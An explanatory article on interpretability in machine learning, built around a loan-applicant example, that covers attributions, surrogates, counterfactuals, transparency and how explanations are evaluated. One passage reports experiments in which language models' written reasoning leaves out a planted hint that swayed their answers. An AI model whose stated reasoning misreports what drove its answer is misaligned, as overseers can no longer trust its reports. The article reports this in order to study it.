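# What interpretability means in machine learning, and how predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and human relevance are evaluated

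## What is being explained, and to whom

Interpretability is the part of machine learning concerned with making models and their predictions understandable to people. Machine learning models are fitted to examples instead of having their rules written by hand, and they are often too large for anyone to read. Statisticians have worked with readable models since the early nineteenth century, when linear regression came into use. Interpretability took off as a field of its own around 2015, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction*. Researchers use the words "interpretation" and "explanation" for very different outputs, from a formula to a diagram of part of a neural network. Many treat the two words as synonyms, though some distinguish them.

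### A small loan model

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists three facts about the borrower, called features: yearly income, the share of that income that goes on debt repayments, and the number of late payments in the previous two years. It also shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The lender sets aside 2,000 records as test data and uses the other 8,000 as training data. During training, a program starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers and keeps changing them until the formula's outputs match the outcomes in the training data about as closely as it can get them. The trained model then uses a new applicant's three features to estimate the probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%.

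The lender needs the test records because a model can do well on its training data by memorising quirks. Accuracy on loans not used in training is better evidence that the model has learned real patterns among borrowers. This evidence is still limited because the test loans come from the same archive as the training loans, and next year's applicants may not resemble the borrowers in that archive.

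Suppose the model is a small neural network, a formula built from layers of simple units, with 5,000 adjustable numbers on the connections between them. The lender can print all 5,000 and still have no idea why the model rated one applicant riskier than another. Researchers call such a model a black box. Some black boxes are also trade secrets, but even if they were disclosed, they would still contain too many numbers for a person to follow.

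An applicant, Dana, asks for a loan. She earns £30,000, spends 45% of it on repayments and has three late payments on file. The network returns 32%, compared with an average of 12% for past applicants. The lender turns her down, and she asks why.

### What an explanation can look like

The lender could have avoided her question by training a rule list instead of the network. The list might refuse anyone with more than two late payments, then refuse any remaining applicant whose repayments exceed 40% of income, and approve everyone else. Dana fails the first rule, and that rule is the explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted into a probability) and cites interpretability as a reason.

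For the network, the most common answer is a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Dana's 32% is 20 points above average, and an attribution might assign 10 of those points to her late payments, 8 to her repayments and 2 to her income. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly earned sum among the players. For Dana, the calculation starts from the average estimate, reveals her features one at a time, and records how far the estimate moves at each step. These movements depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so each feature's score is its average movement across all six possible orders. The work grows quickly with more features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts it at 2^p combinations for p features. *The many Shapley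 values for model explanation* (2019) describes several methods that all use the Shapley value but give different attributions, because they differ in how they refer to the model and to the training data.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. The lender could run all its past applicants through the network and train a rule list to reproduce the network's decisions instead of the true outcomes. If the list agreed with the network on 92% of the test records, the lender might offer it as a summary of the network. A surrogate can also cover a single case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which generates many slightly altered versions of one input and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, with the versions closest to the original counting most. In their notation,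 the explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the original model f in the neighbourhood defined by π, and Ω penalises complexity.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have to change for the decision to be different. With one late payment instead of three and everything else the same, Dana's estimate would have been 19% and the lender would have approved her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this form partly because they describe how a decision depends on external facts without explaining the model's internal logic. One refusal usually has several counterfactuals. Cutting her repayments to 20% of income might also have got Dana approved, and which change is easier depends on her circumstances. *Stop Explaining Black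 Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses this point to argue against the idea that any true counterfactual is good enough. The advice also holds only while the lender keeps the same model, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

Suppose next that the lender replaces the network with a large language model, which reads Dana's file and writes a paragraph of reasoning ("three late payments suggest trouble keeping up") before it recommends refusal. This kind of explanation needs the most care, even though it looks the most natural, because the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a hint planted in the prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer, could sway the model's answer without a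 matching change in its written reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes checking the reasoning by altering the factor it called decisive and asking again. If the lender removes the late payments from Dana's file and the model still recommends refusal, the paragraph was wrong about what mattered. Results vary a great deal by model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scored 16 leading models on how much their answers depended on the individual written steps. The general-purpose models scored below 18%, while o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, scored between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks.

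The last form of explanation describes parts inside the network, such as neurons and circuits. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into a single number and passes that on. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together carry out an identifiable step. A researcher studying the lender's network might find a neuron whose value rises only when late payments and heavy repayments occur together, and trace its connections through to the output. She could test the neuron's role by holding it at zero and seeing whether Dana's estimate falls. Dana herself would probably have little use for this kind of explanation.

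### One applicant or the whole model

Dana's attribution and counterfactual apply only to her, so researchers call them local explanations. A global explanation, such as the surrogate rule list, describes the behaviour of the whole model.

Local explanations can be more accurate than global ones because a relationship that is complicated overall may be simple near one case. *Scope of Interpretability*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of flat prices. Across a whole city, price may depend on size in a complicated way, but for one flat of 100 square metres, the effect of adding or removing 10 may be close to a straight line. However, a local explanation may not hold for other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters a great deal near one case may matter little across the model, and the reverse. Dana got ten points for three late payments, but an applicant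 on £90,000 with the same three late payments might get two, so a bank manager would be mistaken to read Dana's attribution as lending policy.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates methods by when the explaining happens. Model-based interpretability means building a model in a form that shows what it has learned, and post hoc interpretability means analysing a finished model. The rule list that replaced the network is model-based, while the one that imitated it is post hoc, even if the two lists are identical. Restricting the lender to short rule lists may reduce predictive accuracy, because a few rules may not capture the true pattern of default. Analysing the network afterwards leaves its predictions unchanged, but the analysis can misdescribe the network.

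The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and anyone can read off the weights. Multiplying a feature's weight by the difference between Dana's value and the average value gives that feature's Shapley value in one common version of the method, so reading the model and running a post hoc analysis yield the same number. *Methods Overview*, also from the textbook, uses this case to argue against taking the categories too seriously.

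### The world, the model and the reader

The explanation "Dana's application failed because of her late payments" can be evaluated in three ways, each using different evidence. Loan outcomes show whether people with late payments default more often. Experiments that change the late payments and record the network's output show whether they affected the model's decision. Dana herself can say whether the explanation helps her.

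An explanation can match a model's decision and still mislead someone about how to change it. The surrogate rule list and the network both refuse Dana. If she had one late payment, the network would approve her, but the list would still refuse her at its second line because her repayments are 45% of her income.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner demonstration. It examines a choice in the Shapley calculation, which has to fill in the rest of Dana's features when only some are revealed. The calculation can draw the missing features from applicants at large, ignoring any link with the revealed ones, which gives what the paper calls interventional Shapley values. It can also draw them from applicants who resemble Dana in the revealed features, which gives observational ones. The two methods give different results when features are correlated.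 Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using health-survey data on 25,535 people but leaving out body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the observational method gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size.

Chen and colleagues say that whether this is an error depends on the purpose, and they ran two experiments to show it. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their average values in order of rank and measured how fast the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is strong evidence about the model, but the test measures only the model's output, so it provides no evidence about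 lending. The test also differs from real advice because the data included age, which applicants cannot change.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, reversing the earlier result. It spreads credit among correlated genes, which helps a biologist choosing which genes to test next, because she doesn't need to know which of them the model happened to keep. Spreading credit would hurt a loan applicant, who needs to know which entries in her file the bank's model uses.

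Even when a classifier is accurate on test data, an explanation of its predictions may not explain the subject it was trained on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", which belongs to the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was informative about the classifier and useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy it, but worthless as an account of how the two subjects differ. In credit scoring, Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their score, by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, even though this doesn't change their ability to repay.

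Official guidance on US lending law requires a lender's explanation to be faithful to the model but requires little to help the applicant understand it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes the guidance, which says that a lender must disclose the factors it actually scored. For example, a lender that scored the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

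European law requires more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a description of the procedure "actually applied", in terms that would let her understand which of her data the system had used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the duty to explain also covers any difference between the actual result and the one the company gave her.

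Different readers also need different explanations. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bank. A loan officer who wants to validate a recommendation gets a set of similar past applicants. A rejected applicant gets the features that would have to change, and an executive who wants to know whether the model is generally sensible gets a surrogate for the whole model. These explanations would be just as true if they were swapped around, but less useful. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) notes that an applicant's resemblance to someone else who was refused may help a developer check a model, but does very little for the applicant as an explanation.

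Researchers have called models and explanations "interpretable" because of any one of these matches, and Lipton found that papers often used the word without saying what they meant. Murdoch and colleagues proposed judging the matches with the world, the model and the audience separately, and called this the Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant (PDR) framework. Others use "interpretable" for only one of the three. Researchers disagree about which match the word should refer to and whether a single test could cover all three.

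## Interpretability as a model a person can follow

For many researchers, an interpretable model is one that a person can read and work through, like the lender's rule list. Lipton examined this usage in 2016 and concluded that the word had no agreed technical meaning. He thought researchers did not share even an unwritten definition, because they wanted interpretability for different reasons and looked for it in different properties of a model.

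### Why people want it

Models are usually scored using only their predictions and the true outcomes. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those scores don't measure. Lipton found five such motives in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of them. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results are enough and an interpretation adds nothing. It might also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, or being willing to hand over control. Before handing over control, a lender would want to know which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. The lender loses nothing by letting the model decide if it misjudges only applicants whom the loan officers would also misjudge, but the officers' supervision is still worth having if they would catch some of its mistakes.

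Researchers interested in causality hope that a model's associations will suggest hypotheses they can test, as the association between smoking and lung cancer did. The associations a model learns by training for prediction are not guaranteed to be causal, since an unobserved factor may cause both variables. Transferability means that the model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The data supported this because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment, it would have treated them less aggressively, and the prediction would no longer have held.

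Lipton illustrates informativeness by comparing the model to an adviser whose doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student has little to combine with what she already knows. The last motive for interpretability, fair and ethical decisions, arises when courts use predictions of reoffending. Accuracy doesn't show whether the predictions discriminate by race, and people need reasons they can contest.

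One kind of interpretation may serve some of these motives but not others. A list of similar past patients can inform a doctor without revealing how the model works. Lipton therefore separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from it. He points out that humans offer only post hoc explanations. People give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can read the brain process behind those decisions, and a different process may produce the reasons. In a later version of the paper, he adds that researchers had largely avoided the question of what makes such an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred.

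### Three levels of transparency

Lipton describes transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts and its training.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A logistic regression on Dana's three features is easy to simulate because it takes only three multiplications, a sum and a conversion to a probability. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but because human mental capacity is limited, he expects people to disagree about the cut-off by no more than several orders of magnitude.

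Decision trees sort cases using a series of questions. If each applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions, the tree can have 1,024 end points, called leaves. A person can follow one applicant through it in ten steps, even though the whole tree is too large to hold in mind. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

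Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A model does not meet this requirement if its inputs are anonymous codes or complicated combinations of the original measurements. Even with meaningful inputs, a weight can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so a person who reads the weight correctly could still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

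Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. This would reassure a lender whose system retrains every month. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks (those with many layers), and researchers did not understand why the methods for training them worked well.

### No type of model is readable as such

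Researchers often said that linear models were interpretable and deep neural networks were not. Lipton argues that this depends on the level of transparency and on the particular model. Suppose the lender buys 600 facts about each applicant and fits a linear model with 601 adjustable numbers. A neural network that uses only Dana's three features, with two units between input and output, has 11 adjustable numbers. Dana could work through the network with a pocket calculator in a few minutes, but the linear model would take her hours. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large enough ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

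The small network is better only on simulatability, though. Its two middle units may not correspond to anything a loan officer has a name for, and retraining it from a different starting point may produce different numbers.

Linear models also tend to need heavily processed features to compete with deep networks, which can work from raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models came close to a recurrent neural network (a network built for sequences) only with such features. A hospital that chose the linear model would gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify in which sense.

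Researchers have adopted Lipton's terms more readily than his warning about model size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gave each method one of Lipton's levels. Decision trees count as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent. Because each level depends only on the type of method, a tree with 1,000 leaves gets the same level as a tree with four.

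### Rudin's constrained models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that no all-purpose definition exists and thinks researchers should write one for each domain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, a lender might require that the estimated risk of default never falls as late payments rise. Other constraints make each feature contribute separately, enforce a law of physics, or limit the model to a few terms (sparsity).

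Rudin considers sparsity useful for most tabular data with meaningful features, because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because a classifier that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, write the idea as an optimisation problem. Training should find the model f that minimises

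(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

The first term is the average error over the n training cases zᵢ. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, and C sets how much error the designer will accept to reduce the penalty. The constraint rules out some models. The formula does not specify the penalty or the constraint, so the designer must define both. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare this to choosing a measure of predictive performance, where statisticians also have dozens of options and pick whichever suits the task.

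This approach answers much of Lipton's criticism. A lender that fills in the blanks has defined interpretability, as he asked. The approach also excludes the oversized rule lists and trees in his argument, and Rudin complains that older algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do. She accepts large logical models if each individual explanation is short, which corresponds to simulatability for a single prediction. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

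The definition gives less guidance on how to tell whether the constraints have worked. Rudin, Chen and colleagues concede that a model can solve the optimisation problem and still not be interpretable enough to use, and that the definition may need several rounds of revision with domain experts. "Useful to someone" is also a very broad condition. The lender's 5,000-number network would remain unreadable even if it were constrained so that its estimate could only rise with late payments. Rudin handles such cases by placing models on a spectrum from lightly constrained to fully transparent.

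Her example from image recognition falls in between. She and her colleagues added a layer to the end of a neural network that classifies birds. The layer compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and a weighted sum of the similarities determines the predicted species. The model uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so they explain it better than an account made up afterwards. But the network learned what counts as similar during training, and its earlier layers are as hard to understand as those of any other deep network.

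A fully readable model can also mislead people about the world. Rudin notes that many different models may fit the same data about equally well, so a small change in the data can produce a completely different model. She welcomes this variety because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But it is a reason for caution for anyone with Lipton's causal motive, because a rule list based on income might be just as accurate as one based on late payments.

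*Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, describes the state of this programme in 2026. It defines interpretable models as ones whose decision logic is explicit by design and limited to "human-scale complexity". This is narrower than her earlier wording, since a merely useful constraint would no longer be enough. Rudin and her co-authors still prefer such models wherever they are feasible, but they accept that large language models and many other modern systems have no known design of this kind, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

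Lipton's complaint about missing definitions still applies to the wider field. The same researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand.

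### Counting rules and coefficients

The simplest way to measure readability formally is to count the pieces of the model. For rule lists and trees, Rudin replaces the general penalty with λ × size(f), where size is the number of rules or leaves. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce training error by at least one percentage point. Her example is a three-rule list that the CORELS algorithm produced from criminal records in Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

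For scoring systems, which add up points, size is the number of nonzero coefficients. The RiskSLIM algorithm chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 and adds a penalty for each feature used. One of its models uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. A 45-year-old with no previous arrests scores −1, a predicted risk of 11.9%, while a 20-year-old with the same record scores 1, a predicted risk of 50%.

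These counts measure the length of the model as written. A computer can do the counting once people have chosen λ and decided what to count. The counts ignore meaning. If the lender renamed "late payments" as "feature 17", the rule list would be the same size but much harder to follow. The counts also don't show whether eight leaves are easier to follow than eight coefficients. Billa and colleagues use sparsity and tree size as proxies for interpretability, but they consider it impossible to compare objectively across different types of model, so they compare the methods mainly on predictive performance. Only experiments with people can show how well the counts match the effort of following a model.

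### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to include meaning in the definition of interpretability. The "model" in the title is a general theory, which they apply to an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring each one, and limited computing power. They call a model interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions, which they express as symmetries (properties that stay the same when something else changes).

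- **Shared concepts.** Any change that raises a concept's score for the user must also raise it for the model. If the user thinks a second applicant has a heavier repayment burden than Dana, the model must rank the two applicants the same way.
- **Dependence on concepts alone.** A change that leaves every concept score the same must leave the prediction the same. If postcode is not among the lender's concepts and affects none of them, moving Dana to another street cannot change her estimate.
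- **A manageable formula.** The model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. If the user can handle straight-line relationships, the test is whether f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every shift δ. The function f(c) = c passes. For f(c) = c², the right-hand side comes to c² + δ², so it fails.

Each condition also has a measure of how far a model violates it. For dependence on concepts, the measure is the share, from 0 to 1, of the output's directions of change that the concepts do not cover.

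By this standard, ordinary linear models and decision trees fail all three conditions, because they assume that their inputs are concepts the user shares. That seems harsh for Dana's file, where a loan officer understands every entry, but fair for a model that reads pixels. This criticism is close to Lipton's objection about decomposability. His objection about size is harder to fit into the theory. Barbiero and colleagues agree that nobody could process a rule with a thousand conditions, but the straight-line test checks only the shape of the formula, so a weighted sum of 600 concepts passes as easily as a sum of three.

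The theory also bears on the claim in *Position* that language models have no known readable design. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that organises its internal calculations around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts and 101,000 unlabelled ones. About 500 of the labelled concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. They acknowledge that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect, but restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

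Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A model that predicted from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a "residual", a second path that can carry information the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. They present this as evidence that language models can be interpretable without performing worse. But the concepts don't explain what the residual contributes, and when the researchers switched it off, their best model did about as poorly as the concept-only one. Some language models now route much of their computation through named concepts, which *Position* does not allow for, but a person still can't follow one of these models from input to output.

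Barbiero and colleagues argue that once someone has fixed the conditions, they can be checked mathematically, without a user study. They reserve user studies for choosing the conditions and deciding how to present the results. People are also needed to say what the concepts mean. In the story experiment, software extracted the concepts automatically, but another of the team's tests shows the risk of relying on software for this. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and had three models that handle both images and text judge which copies were redder. All three often ranked the copies incorrectly, and two sometimes changed their answer when the same pair of images appeared in reverse order.

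### Description length

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability without a vocabulary of concepts, as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings. It compares interpretability to description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the model. A short program can reproduce Newton's law of gravity, which is a one-line formula, but a program that reproduces a network with a million unrelated weights must list them all.

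On this view, interpretability does not depend on data or knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1, because the formula would have the same structure. Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" for the ability to connect a model to existing science. Astronomers have simple formulas for the density of dark matter at different distances from the centre of a galaxy's halo. They understand what each parameter does, so the formulas are interpretable, but they can't explain why the formulas have that shape. For Rudin, however, a model can be interpretable because it obeys the known structure of its domain.

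Description length, taken literally, doesn't involve a human. It would be hard to use as a score because no program can compute it for every model, and Gambhir and colleagues don't offer a numerical substitute. A short description can also be very hard to follow. A pseudo-random number generator is a short program whose output looks random, so it would count as highly interpretable by description length, yet Gambhir and colleagues use one as their example of something people can predict in principle but not in practice.

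They rank types of model from least to most interpretable: proprietary systems, deep networks, simpler methods such as ensembles of decision trees, and short fitted formulas. They call this ranking subjective because users decide what they can interpret. Proprietary systems rank lowest because nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple it is. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Judging from its documentation, she thinks people could follow the formula if the company published it.

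## Interpretability as explanation to a person

An explanation may make sense to one reader and not to another, whereas a rule list has the same length for every reader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) includes the reader in its definition of interpretability, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Both a readable model and a post hoc explanation of an unreadable one can meet this definition. If a loan applicant understands why a lender's neural network refused her, the explanation meets the definition even if she could never work through the network's 5,000 numbers.

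Doshi-Velez and Kim give no formal definition of an explanation and propose testing by experiment which explanations people understand. In their view, most researchers at the time relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as rule lists, and then looked for the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim found this reasonable up to a point, since people are the right judges of what people understand. But this approach gave no way to compare the interpretability of a model that uses few features with that of one that matches each case to a few typical examples.

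### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when engineers have studied a problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that people trust it despite its flaws. Their examples of systems that don't need explanations include mail sorting by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance.

In other cases, they argue, people want a system to be safe or fair as well as accurate, and designers often can't express all of these goals in a formula they could use to train and test the model. The model then learns to satisfy an incomplete statement of the problem, and a score based on the same statement won't reveal what is missing. A person who sees the model's reasoning can compare it with everything she cares about, including things she never thought to write down.

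Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. The lender's 8,000 training loans leave some doubt about how often people like Dana default, but a statistician can put a margin of error on that estimate. Suppose, though, that nobody at the lender thought about parental leave, and the network treats a year of reduced income as a bad sign. Neither a margin of error nor more records of the same kind would address this problem, because the lender never stated how it wanted to treat new parents.

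Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this sort. Scientists want knowledge but can't fully specify what counts as knowledge. Engineers can't list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases are noticed only afterwards. A designer may have chosen the wrong target, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. The last situation is a trade-off between two well-defined goals, such as privacy and predictive quality. It fits the argument less well, because someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, and an explanation of the model's predictions would do little to settle that.

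### Three levels of evaluation

The most direct test of an explanation is to give it to the people who will use it and see whether they do their work better. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors should diagnose patients with it, or at least do part of that task. Researchers then look for results such as more errors caught or less discrimination. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Such experiments are slow, and experts' time is expensive.

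Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three tasks:

- In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. For Dana's file, the right answer is whatever the network returns, even if the network is wrong about her.
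- In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one.

A forced choice records which explanation participants prefer, so an invented explanation can win if it sounds better. In the two simulation tasks, researchers can check participants' answers by running the files through the model. But participants who know that the lender approves most people could score well by always predicting approval, so the experiment needs a comparison group that sees no explanation.

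Functionally-grounded evaluation assesses explanations without human subjects. The researcher uses a formal quantity, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This is inexpensive, and it may be the only option when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

Each simpler level of evaluation relies on evidence from a more demanding one. Suppose a researcher cuts the lender's decision tree from 20 leaves to 12 without losing accuracy. To claim that the smaller tree is easier to understand, she needs experimental evidence that people predict the outputs of small trees better than those of large ones. If she also claims that it will help loan officers catch bad refusals, she needs evidence that people who do well on the prediction task also do well at catching them. She can use other researchers' experiments if the trees and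 people they studied were similar enough for the results to apply.

Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open how far such results generalize. They imagine a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell holds a method's measured performance on a task. An algorithm could search the table for hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, as a shop predicts what a customer will like from the ratings of similar customers. Filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

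They therefore guess at some of the factors that determine what explanation a person needs, which researchers could test more easily with simplified tasks. One factor is how much time the person has. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator checking an abusive post both have to judge a single case quickly, so they may need similar explanations, while a biologist exploring a large dataset may have days. Another is the form of the "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, which might be raw measurements, familiar concepts or whole examples. A third is expertise. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which conflicts with measuring interpretability by simply counting rules and coefficients.

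### How people explain things to each other

The levels describe where to test an explanation but offer little guidance on what a good one contains. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) addressed that question using philosophy and psychology, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

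One of the most important findings, in his view, is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door if the questioner expected it to stay closed. It's a poor answer if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do either. A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil.

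Suppose the lender approved someone Dana knows who has the same income and, like her, three late payments, but who spends only 20% of his income on repayments. If she asks why the lender treated her differently, the answer is her repayments. If she instead compares herself with someone who has the same repayments but only one late payment, the answer is the late payments. Her feature attribution is also contrastive, but it always compares her with the average applicant. It therefore gives late payments ten points and repayments eight in both cases, and may not answer the question she asked.

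To explain an outcome by contrast, a system has to work out the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, which people often leave unstated. Miller suggests using the normal case by default, so that a patient diagnosed with glaucoma would see how she differs from typical people without that diagnosis. Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil, and think people who are merely curious may want the whole chain of causes.

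People also select only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller cites a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to pick out causes that are unusual or intentional, and a cause's probability matters less than one might expect. For the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, "faulty seals" seems a better explanation than "oxygen in the atmosphere" because oxygen is present at every launch, even though oxygen was the more certain cause.

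Several of the experiments Miller describes show that people prefer simple explanations. In one, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and suffered from fatigue and nausea. They preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to the combined explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. Three separate causes at once are unlikely, so the participants may have been reasoning soundly about probability. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling participants how common each disease was, in setups where the combination was more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause weakened, but people chose the combination only when it was much more likely. People also accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe.

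Finally, explanation is social, and people adapt it to what they think the listener already knows. In another experiment, participants explained to a partner why a boy, George, had assaulted someone in a school fight. Those who thought their partner already knew about George's character cited the circumstances, and those who thought the partner knew the circumstances talked about George. People also expect what they are told to be relevant. Participants who predicted a student's grades from his study hours made less extreme predictions when they also received irrelevant details about him. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random. A long list of minor features could weaken an explanation in the same way.

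A test of explanations should therefore state the question being answered. Otherwise two participants may have different foils in mind and disagree about an explanation for reasons unrelated to its quality. The findings on simplicity and coherence are more worrying. A loan officer who has always believed that late payments matter will probably like an explanation that cites them, whether or not the network used them. Miller suggests that if the purpose is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. The person giving the explanation then wants something different from the person receiving it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) repeats the warning that relying on human evaluation can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. It recommends judging a method at several levels of detail, from the simplest description to the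 most complete, so that the method isn't judged on its simplest explanation alone.

Most of the experiments Miller reviews concern everyday events and human behaviour rather than model outputs. He argues that people will bring the same expectations to machines. This is plausible for someone like Dana, but less so for an auditor, who may want the full list of causes that ordinary people find tedious.

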